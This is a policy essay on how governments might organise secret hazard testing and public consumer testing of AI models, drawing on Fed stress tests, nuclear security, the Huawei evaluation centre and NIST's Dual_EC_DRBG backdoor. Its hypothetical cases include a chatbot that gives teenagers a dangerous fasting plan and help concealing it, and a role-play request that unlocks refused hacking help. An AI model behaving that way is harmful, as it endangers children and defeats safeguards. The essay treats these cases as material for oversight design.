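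The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of its stress test results but lets it decide how much detail to include. The Fed goes beyond this requirement every June by publishing each bank's projected losses, revenues and capital ratios, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025).

The confidential ratings have failed more obviously. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The public learned this from a review that the Fed published seven weeks later. The bank had grown so fast that it had not yet faced a Fed stress test, which would have given investors a public result. Publishing the warnings might have forced the bank to act sooner, or it might only have started the run earlier.

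### What investors learned

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the New York Fed, found that before the Federal Reserve published its 2009 stress test results, investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. After the results came out, banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected had worse stock returns.

Later tests are harder to study because good news raises one bank's share price while bad news lowers another's, and the changes cancel out in an average. Flannery and colleagues therefore measured the size of unusual price movements, regardless of direction, for nine announcements up to 2015. Most brought significantly larger price movements than usual, and trading also increased. The shares of riskier and more heavily indebted banks moved most. Shares of banks outside the test also reacted, especially if they normally moved with those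 of the tested banks.

The same study found little evidence of harm. Analysts kept covering the tested banks, and their forecasts did not become less accurate. The banks did not significantly change the mix of their loans or lend less to one another. But most of the announcements came in calm years for banking, and the data could not show changes within each type of loan.

Five of the six economists behind these two studies worked at the New York Fed, which is part of the system that runs the tests. Their affiliation matters less because share prices are public and others can repeat the work. Flannery and colleagues cite less favorable research by others, which suggests that the announcements became less informative over time.

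### When naming weak banks does harm

Banks can insure one another against losses only while nobody knows which of them will lose money. Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, model how disclosure can destroy this insurance, a problem economists call the Hirshleifer effect. In a 2015 version of the paper, they conclude that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times.

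For example, suppose investors cannot tell ten banks apart and will fund them only if their average quality is at least 60. In normal times, five banks score 90 and five score 50, so the average is 70 and all ten get funds. Naming the five weak banks would cut off their funding. In bad times, four banks score 80 and six score 40, so the average is 56 and no bank gets funds. If the regulator names two of the weak banks, the other eight average exactly 60 and get funds. If it names all six, only the four strong banks get funds.

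Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes a disclosure that backfired. In early 1932 a new government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to distressed American banks. A law passed that July required it to report the borrowers by name, and Congress quickly released the names. Banks became reluctant to borrow for fear of looking fragile, and a larger wave of failures followed. The publicity was probably not the only cause, since the economy had many other problems in 1932, but it discouraged banks from seeking help. In 2009, by contrast, the weak banks had six months to find capital and a promise of public money if they could not find it.

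The argument for keeping quiet about weak banks does not apply to consumer AI products. If investors can't tell weak banks from strong ones, they may fund both, so a weak bank may survive and the economy may be better off. But voters gain nothing from being unable to tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one.

### The dispute over the Fed's models

The Fed named the banks it stress-tested but for years withheld part of how it calculated their losses. Until 2018 it described its models only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it explained certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not fully disclose the models.

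Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, describe a trade-off in keeping stress-test models secret from banks. A bank that knows the model can game the test, for example by buying assets whose risks the model underestimates, but a bank that doesn't know it may avoid lending that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can solve the second problem by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best in some cases, such as when a shortage of capital would not be very costly.

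Banks have gamed the test without seeing the full models. Barr recalls that in the late 2010s some of them bought cheap, short-term protection against a deep recession like the one in the test. This cut their projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real recession, the protection would have become too expensive to renew.

The secrecy of the Federal Reserve's stress tests became a legal problem once the results had binding consequences. Since 2020, each bank's result has helped determine how much capital it must hold. In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish drafts of the models and scenarios and invite comments. The Fed announced the same month that it would do so. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed argued that banks would plan better, and might lend more, if they understood what their capital requirements depended on.

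Barr (2025) gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, including that banks would find out where the models were too lenient and might crowd into the same assets. He also argued that banks would complain only about the parts that raised their requirements, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test, and that the Fed could not take the details back if publishing them turned out to be a mistake. Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have projected about $115 billion more capital for the banks than the old ones did. The Fed expected changes to a fourth model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted they would.

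In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would keep banks' existing requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, took this as a sign that the tests were already stagnating. On 30 September the Board voted 6–1 to adopt the changes (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bank associations welcomed the result (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), but Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that it would make banks less resilient. It is too early to tell who is right, because the banks have had little time to adapt to the published models.

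Barr would have set capital requirements by ordinary regulation and kept the stress test as a flexible way to look for weaknesses. The Fed would have published each bank's results by name but not its own models. AI testers may also have to choose between binding rules and flexible, secret tests, because a company has a better claim to see the rules when the result can restrict its business. However, a bank that learns the Fed's models can do little more than game the test, while someone who obtains a weapons test may be able to use its contents.

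### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian reactors, has published safety findings for each plant since 2000 under its Reactor Oversight Process. The commission grades each finding by color, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red for the most serious. Plants with worse findings get more inspections.

The commission treats security differently. In October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks, it took its website down to remove material that might help terrorists, and then restored pages in stages. In August 2004 it announced that it would stop publishing the results of security inspections. It partly reversed this decision in 2006, when it began to release the cover letters of the inspection reports, which show whether inspectors found a problem but do not describe the weakness.

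The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stage a mock attack on each nuclear plant at least once every three years and to report the results to Congress each year in classified and unclassified versions.

The commission decides what to keep secret mostly by the subject of an inspection, so a lack of published detail about a plant's guards doesn't show how good they are. But outsiders have twice had reason to doubt its work on security. In September 2003 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the commission had played down some problems. In one case, inspectors found a guard asleep for more than half an hour and issued no formal citation.

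The second case began in March 2007, when a former security manager wrote to the commission about guards sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The commission referred the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, which found no evidence for it. In September a New York television station broadcast a guard's video of colleagues asleep. The commission then investigated, confirmed the problem and proposed a $65,000 fine. Secrecy did not cause the original mistake, but it left the public reliant on a guard's video to learn about the problem.

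Nuclear security is easier to oversee than AI in two ways. Most security findings concern one plant and one repair, since the owner cannot sell copies of the plant and can post more guards there the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also demand access and shut a reactor down, whereas CAISI relies on voluntary agreements.

### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 to look for security weaknesses in the Chinese company's equipment before British telephone networks relied on it. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could examine the company's source code.

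In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this arrangement because Huawei was in effect paying for the inspection of its own products. In 2014 the government set up an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, with members from government, the telephone companies and Huawei. Ernst & Young audited the laboratory's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

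At first the board reported that the arrangement was adequately controlling the risks to national security. In 2018 it said it could offer only limited assurance, and in 2019 it explained why. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it had inspected was the code running in Britain's networks. The board added that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state was responsible for the defects.

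The board left out the technical details of individual flaws, which the laboratory had given to Huawei and the network operators. Readers could therefore learn that Huawei's engineering was poor, and why, without learning how to attack a particular exchange. But they had to take the board's word that it had seen no sign of deliberate sabotage.

In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Its main stated reason was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, making its products harder to assess. The board's frank reporting did not directly cause the ban, but it did not prevent it either.

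Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a security agency can supervise secret testing and still publish harsh conclusions about a named company. It is weaker evidence about how that agency would treat a British company. Huawei also tolerated public criticism partly because it wanted to keep selling to British networks, whereas an American AI developer would lose much less by refusing to lend a model to a foreign institute. Both kinds of tester need to know that they have examined the version in use, but a chatbot may change far more often than the software in a telephone network.

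### NIST, the NSA and a random number generator

NIST publishes the cryptographic standards that protect much of the world's internet traffic, and the law requires it to consult the NSA about them. The NSA has expert cryptographers, but it also collects intelligence by breaking other people's codes. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted.

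Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG used two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator replaced its secret number *s* with a coordinate of the point *sP* and produced its output from a coordinate of *sQ*.

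Suppose whoever chose the two points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Anyone with *d* could use one output to reconstruct *sQ* and multiply it by *d*, which gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. That point determines the generator's next secret number, so they could predict everything it produced afterwards. The generator dropped 16 bits of each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities.

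Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this danger in August 2007 but did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*. The generator stayed in the standard. In September 2013 news organizations reported on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) says the reports described a $250 million-a-year NSA program to make systems easier to exploit, partly by influencing standards, and gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example.

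Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft revision of the standard. That July a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, published a review of how NIST writes its standards. The panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

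The damage extended beyond NIST's reputation. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that somebody had replaced the generator's point *Q*. An intruder had apparently used the same weakness for a new purpose.

### The unexplained seeds

Many people also came to suspect the numbers that the NSA had supplied for another standard, a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures that NIST published in 2000. A published "seed" determined each curve. Anyone could run the seed through a hash function and confirm that it produced the curve, but nobody outside the NSA could tell where the seed had come from. An agency that secretly knew how to break a rare kind of curve could have tried seeds until one produced a curve of that kind.

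People distrusted the NSA's role in NIST's standards before the NIST curves existed. In the early 1990s, supporters of a rival method accused the NSA of putting a back door in an earlier signature standard, according to *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015). Suspicion of the curves was understandable after the news about Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) argues in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

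The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like a request for a raise for "Bob and Jerry". According to an account quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the colleague who wrote the code did not remember the details either, and a search for archives found nothing. Solinas died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the phrase, and people tried to guess it.

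In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers, using its Claude model, showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. For the widely used curve P-256, the clock was at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd seed it tried.

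This leaves very little room for a back door. If the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion options (2³⁰). A technique Bernstein and Lange had described for choosing a weak curve required about 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many. With a billion options, the NSA could have exploited only a weakness that affected at least one curve in a billion or so, and a weakness that common would probably have turned up in a quarter-century of public research.

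The program generated about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no convincing reason why some are missing. The estimate of a billion options generously allows for this.

Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could have prevented the speculation by publishing one paragraph in 1997 explaining where its seeds came from. Another group, Brainpool, avoided the problem in 2005 by taking its seeds from the digits of π and *e*, which nobody could suspect it of choosing.

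The NSA supplied unexplained numbers in both cases. One set was apparently a trap and the other was harmless, but for years the public could not be sure which was which. This is a reason for anyone building a secret AI benchmark to record how they chose each task and threshold while they still remember, even if only an inspector with a clearance ever reads the record.

AI testing is harder to check than cryptography because a cryptographic standard has to be public for anyone to use it. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because they had the complete design, but nobody outside the government can look for flaws in the classified benchmark for covered models. The NSA also has more authority than it did in 2006, when it advised NIST and NIST made the final decision. The NSA's Director now decides which AI models are covered.

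### How the four compare

| | Duty to publish | Separation of staff | Outside review | Security agency's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | The law requires a summary of stress-test results | One division oversees both ratings and stress tests | Public comments, courts and researchers using market prices | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Its own policy for findings by plant; the law for a yearly report on mock attacks | Separate offices for reactor safety and security | Congress, its auditors and the commission's inspector general | Advises on threats |
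| Huawei centre | No law; the board's terms provided for yearly reports | Huawei employed the testers, and a separate board wrote the reports | A yearly audit by accountants | GCHQ officials led the board |
| NIST cryptography | Standards have to be public, but the reasons for them did not | NSA staff helped to develop the standards | Public comments, and an expert panel after the scandal | The law required NIST to consult the NSA |

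A legal duty to publish seems to help most with continuity. The Fed has published results for named banks every year since 2012, under presidents of both parties, while political officials could tell CAISI to stop because no law required it to publish. But a legal duty guarantees only what the law specifies. Dodd-Frank requires a summary, and the Fed chose to publish much more.

Separating the staff seems to matter less than one might expect. Huawei paid the people who tested its equipment, but the public reports were still severe because someone else wrote them and the network operators could see the underlying findings. The nuclear commission has separate offices, but this separation did not help it take the warning about Peach Bottom seriously.

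The two cases with a strong security agency turned out very differently, perhaps because the agencies had different goals. GCHQ wanted safe British networks, so it had reason to expose flaws in Huawei's equipment. The NSA wanted to protect American systems but also to read foreign messages, and a flaw in a popular standard could help it read them. It has a similar conflict when it tests AI models, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for espionage but dangerous if others use it.

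Outsiders needed evidence of their own to catch the mistakes, such as the guard's video from Peach Bottom or the published design of Dual_EC_DRBG.

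## Ways to divide the work between institutions

A government that wants both kinds of AI testing can put them in one body with separate divisions, give them to two bodies, spread them across existing agencies, or rely on independent assessors who report to it. Two hypothetical findings show how these arrangements differ.

In the cyber finding, government testers learn that an unreleased model can take over a simulated corporate network while human defenders try to stop it. In the child-safety finding, testers posing as 13-year-olds ask a popular chatbot for help losing weight. It sometimes gives them a dangerous fasting plan and tells them how to hide it from their parents.

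The chatbot in the child-safety finding gives the bad advice far more often after a particular role-play request, and the same request also gets it to help with hacking it would normally refuse. Parents need to know about the advice, but criminals could use the exact wording of the request.

### One body with two divisions

If a single body did both jobs, its hazard division would immediately report the cyber finding to the developer and the security agencies and keep the method secret. A publication rule could still require the division to release the overall score and a general warning to network operators. The consumer division would send the failed answers to the chatbot's maker, wait perhaps two weeks for a reply, and then publish the result and name the chatbot.

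This arrangement works well for the role-play request. A consumer tester could ask a colleague who tests for hazards to try the request on hacking questions the same afternoon. The public report would describe the advice to children without printing the request.

The chatbot's maker may also lend the body its unreleased models, and could threaten to stop if the rating is harsh. Under a voluntary agreement, the director would have to take that threat seriously. Hazard work could also take up most of the staff's time. If the body has ten people who are good at drawing out a model's abilities, and the cyber finding needs eight of them for a month, the consumer division will publish very little that month. A single order from above could also silence both divisions.

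### Two bodies, one secret and one public

A secret body would handle the cyber finding much as the hazard division would. The public body could resemble the road safety agency that publishes crash-test data. It would publish the child-safety finding without asking a security official for permission. The chatbot's maker would have less to threaten it with, because it would need only ordinary accounts for its tests and would not borrow unreleased models.

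The role-play request would be harder to handle. The public body's testers have no reason to ask a weight-loss chatbot about hacking, so they might publish the request in full, as careful researchers normally would. If the secret body found the request first, it might classify it, and the public body might not learn that children were at risk.

A duty to share information would reduce both dangers. Before publishing a report, the public body would send the secret body any unusual method it describes for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The secret body would have five working days to remove the wording of that method, but could not block the rest of the report. The secret body could also ask the public body to test a named product using children's accounts, without explaining why.

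### A network of agencies

On 31 January 2025, the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, set up as a network rather than a new legal body. It links the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory (LNE), and PEReN, a government office whose data scientists help regulators examine online platforms. Two offices steer it: the General Secretariat for Defense and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, and the economy ministry's department for business.

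In a network like this, the cyber finding would naturally go to the cybersecurity agency, and the child-safety finding to the testing laboratory or the office that helps regulators. Each already has suitable staff. If they agreed on how to record a model's version, settings and grading, readers could compare their results. CAISI published two different scores for GLM-5.2 six days apart, which shows why such an agreement would be useful.

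The role-play request might reach two agencies or none. One agency could publish the wording while another was still warning the developer, or each could assume that the other was dealing with it. A network therefore needs one office to assign such findings, and that office may have interests of its own. In France, one steering office is responsible for security and the other for the success of French business, and neither has consumers as its main concern.

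Members of the TRAINS Taskforce in the United States test AI for national-security hazards, but the country has no equivalent group for consumer products.

### Independent assessors

Assessors who work inside a company could see the cyber capability as soon as its own staff did. They should tell the government at the same time as the company, because network operators need the weeks before release to prepare. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious or unresolved concerns to reach a government body when other checks, such as the company's board, have failed to deal with them. Trying those checks first makes sense for a weakness in a company's internal monitoring, but it would be too slow for the cyber finding.

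They might miss the child-safety finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how companies use AI internally, and mention wider investigations as a later step. A consumer group with a few ordinary accounts would be more likely to notice the bad advice.

If the assessors did discover the role-play request, they could test it on both subjects and tell the developer immediately. Their contract would then determine what they could tell parents. With strong publication rights, they could describe the danger without revealing the request's wording, but with weaker rights they might have to withhold both.

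Assessors' independence depends partly on who pays them. A company that hires its own assessor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one next time. A government that pays for the assessor removes that problem but may expect discretion in return.

| | One body | Two bodies | Network | Independent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Good access, but a harsh rating may put it at risk | Good access for the secret body; the public body doesn't need it | Developers may have to deal with several agencies | Best inside the company, on the company's terms |
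| Classified data | Hazard division | Secret body | Security agencies | Only assessors with clearances |
| Scarce staff | Easy to share, but hazard work may take them all | Some duplication | Each agency uses its own specialists | Can offer higher pay, but may take staff from government |
| Independence from security agencies | Weak without a publication rule | Strong for the public body | Depends on who coordinates | Depends on who pays |
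| Independence from companies | At risk if the body borrows models from firms it rates | Strong for the public body | Varies by agency | Weak if the company chooses its assessor |
| Speed | Fast within the body | Fast, except for shared findings | Slowed by coordination | Fast discovery, but contracts may delay publication |
| Resistance to political orders | One order can stop everything | An order to one body leaves the other working | Strong unless one office controls the network | Strong for private groups, weaker for those that need a license |
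| Who handles the role-play request | The director | The public body, after a short review | Whichever agency the coordinator chooses | The assessor and the developer, under their contract |

### The case for one body

The most important AI testing skills are useful for both secret testing and public evaluation. Someone who knows how to get around a model's refusals can test a hacking tool or a children's chatbot. Transformer describes CAISI as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. If the government split CAISI in two, each half might be too small to test a frontier model properly.

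Consumer testing needs people whom a hazard team may not have, such as child psychologists and specialists in election law. A public body could hire them and borrow a red-teamer for a few weeks when it needed one. Staff who do both kinds of testing may also drift toward whichever one ministers consider urgent. UK AISI has the expertise to study bias, but bias is outside its remit.

Developers would also benefit from having one contact in government. They could agree once on how to transfer a model, who may see it and how to report a flaw, instead of negotiating with several agencies. This is a good reason to combine hazard tests in one agency, since they need the developer's help. Consumer tests would gain little from joining them, because they work best when the company doesn't know a tester is asking the questions.

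The best argument for a single body is that ordinary products can give early signs of dangerous abilities. The child-safety testers came across a way to unlock hacking help while asking about diets. DualChem revealed both knowledge relevant to weapons and a weakness in how products refuse requests. Separate bodies could have a duty to share dangerous findings, but their testers might not recognize which findings to share. Colleagues who discuss their work every day may notice connections they weren't looking for.

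### The case for separating them

A public body with its own legal authority could issue warnings without waiting for security clearance. Suppose a million children use a chatbot and one in 5,000 gets bad advice from it each week. That is 200 children a week, so delaying a warning by 30 days for a security review would expose about 860 more children to the advice. Few consumer test results contain anything a security official would need to remove, so most such delays would not improve security.

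Giving consumer evaluations to a separate agency would not by itself prevent other officials from vetoing its reports. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but a White House official outside the department helped to stop its public reports in June. A new consumer agency could receive a similar instruction unless the law required it to publish. Security officials might also classify a result that concerned both hacking and children, so a separate agency would still need the five-day limit.

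Developers may also share more with a secret body that never rates their products. If one institution does both jobs, a company that lends it a model with the safeguards off has to worry that other staff could use the testers' findings to write a damaging public rating. If the company holds back its best model as a result, the government may miss that model's cyber capabilities.

A single body could address companies' worry about confidential material by requiring its consumer testers to use only the public version of a product and never see that material. Companies would still have to trust the director, who sees both kinds of work, to keep them apart. The worry is reasonable, although companies' objections to publicity deserve some suspicion because a firm may describe an embarrassing result as a breach of trust. Using separate institutions is an easier way to address the worry than relying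 on a promise from one.

### Proposals in Washington

Several American proposals would change who tests AI. The three congressional texts discussed below differ mainly in who would test for hazards and how much of that testing the public would see. None of them requires anyone to test how chatbots treat ordinary users.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, comes closest to giving both kinds of testing to a single body. It would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, still inside NIST, with up to $20 million a year. The center would conduct classified and unclassified tests under voluntary agreements. Its director could also test any other AI system he or she considered relevant, so the center could test a children's chatbot but would not have to.

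Under the bill's text of 16 June, the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", which allows selective disclosure. The threshold for testing would be more public than under Executive Order 14409, where it is classified. The bill requires the center to publish a definition of the covered systems, including the capabilities that qualify.

The bill also exempts anything that developers share with the center from freedom-of-information requests, and lets the center publish it only with the developer's consent. A developer that lent the center a model could argue that the model's test scores count as shared information. If that reading prevailed, American companies could block reports on their own models, while the center could still publish reports on Chinese models that anyone can download. The law would then reinforce CAISI's current practice of publishing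 mainly about Chinese models.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed that the Energy Department do the testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Mandatory participation would solve the problem of access, since a company could not punish the testers by withdrawing its cooperation.

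The bill would also create the most secretive program of the three. The tests and any third-party assessments would be classified. Developers would get a formal report on their models, and Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight, with yearly updates. The bill contains no provision for releasing results to the public.

The bill's definition of "loss of control" includes a system that behaves contrary to its designers' instructions. A chatbot that ignored its maker's rules for talking to children might therefore fall within the classified program. The government's evidence about that chatbot could stay secret, although the bill does not stop others from testing it.

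Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, favor independent assessors. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have CAISI license private "independent verification organizations". Each large developer would have to hire one to audit its compliance with the law and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, argues that private groups are more agile than a federal regulator. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the approach because it avoids writing into law detailed technical standards that would soon go out of date.

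Developers would publish their risk assessments and results and have to explain any redactions, much as in California. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the audits would go to CAISI, and state attorneys general could request them. CAISI would periodically publish a summary of the auditors' findings across companies, with redactions to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. Because the summary would combine the findings, readers might not learn which company had a problem.

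The draft covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. The cyber finding could easily qualify. The bad advice to children would not, even if it harmed more than 50 of them, because it is not one of the causes the draft lists.

A Federation of American Scientists plan by Mingyan Liu would have the Defense Department choose existing federally funded research centers to check the standards for evaluating frontier models. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final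 decisions.

This would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the security agencies. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list, so that center is an awkward choice to check the NSA's work. The plan also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models.

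In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a plan that combines outside testing with government power. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block risky training. He also proposed limiting what companies may redact, which would help the public learn about a bad result, though the assessors would still look for severe risks rather than poor advice to teenagers.

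Transformer reports that some other lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Commerce Secretary study moving CAISI elsewhere within the department. The Energy Department would give testers better access to nuclear expertise and computing power, but it would be an odd place to run a public rating of children's chatbots.

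None of these proposals had become law as of the latest reports. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0 on 25 June but put off possible changes to its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

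Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

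The Great American AI Act lost the support of most Democrats because it would have overridden too many state laws, according to Transformer. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It keeps the earlier bill's licensed auditors and public reports by developers. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

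### Safeguards for a combined body

If a government chose a single body anyway, it would need four safeguards, preferably in law so that officials could not quietly drop them.

The publication rule should set out, before testing begins, what the body will publish on each subject. The body might publish every consumer result with the product's name, every cyber score without the method, and only general findings about biological and chemical weapons. For a result like the child-safety finding, it would publish the harm but withhold the wording of the role-play request. Anyone outside the body who wanted it to withhold something else would have to ask in writing and give a reason. The rule could not stop a president from ordering the body to withhold a result, but it would ensure a record of the order.

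Secrecy should also have a deadline. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, required officials to set a declassification date for each secret, with a default of ten years if they couldn't determine an earlier date. Ten years is far too long for a cyber result, since open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones within about a year. A combined body could review cyber secrets every six months and publish them unless an official renewed the secrecy in writing. Automatic release would be reckless for weapons information, which may stay dangerous for decades, so if officials miss a deadline for such information, the file should go to an outside reviewer instead.

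For consumer results, security staff could have five working days to propose cuts. If they missed the deadline, the body would publish.

The outside reviewer would need a security clearance and a job that did not depend on the testing body's director or on the agencies that use its hazard tests. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office could fill this role because it works for Congress. The reviewer would check the results against the body's register of planned tests and report publicly.

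The reviewer could read a random sample of the secret results instead of all of them. Suppose the body keeps 60 results secret in a year, including six embarrassing consumer results that officials have hidden among them. A reviewer who read 20 of the 60 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six. This assumes the reviewer can recognize a consumer result in a secret file, which is a good reason to choose someone who understands AI products as well as security.

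Finally, the body should publish a count of the tests it has withheld. Since 2015, American law has required a similar public count, each year, of the applications granted and denied by the secret court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. A testing body might report that it had completed 100 tests and withheld the results of 34, of which 20 were on biology, 12 on cyberattacks and two on consumer products. Readers could then ask why it withheld the two consumer-product results.

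A count of withheld results can reveal too much when the numbers are small. If only one company released a model that quarter, readers could guess whose results the body had withheld. They still could not tell whether the model had passed, as long as the body withheld all results on certain subjects, whatever the outcome.

The AI Security and Innovation Act contains none of these safeguards, but Congress could add them without redesigning the center. Congress could set a rule for publication instead of leaving the choice to the director, state that a test score does not belong to the developer, and put the count in the yearly report the bill already requires. The outside reviewer would be the hardest to add, because the agencies that supply classified information would have to let someone they do not control read it.
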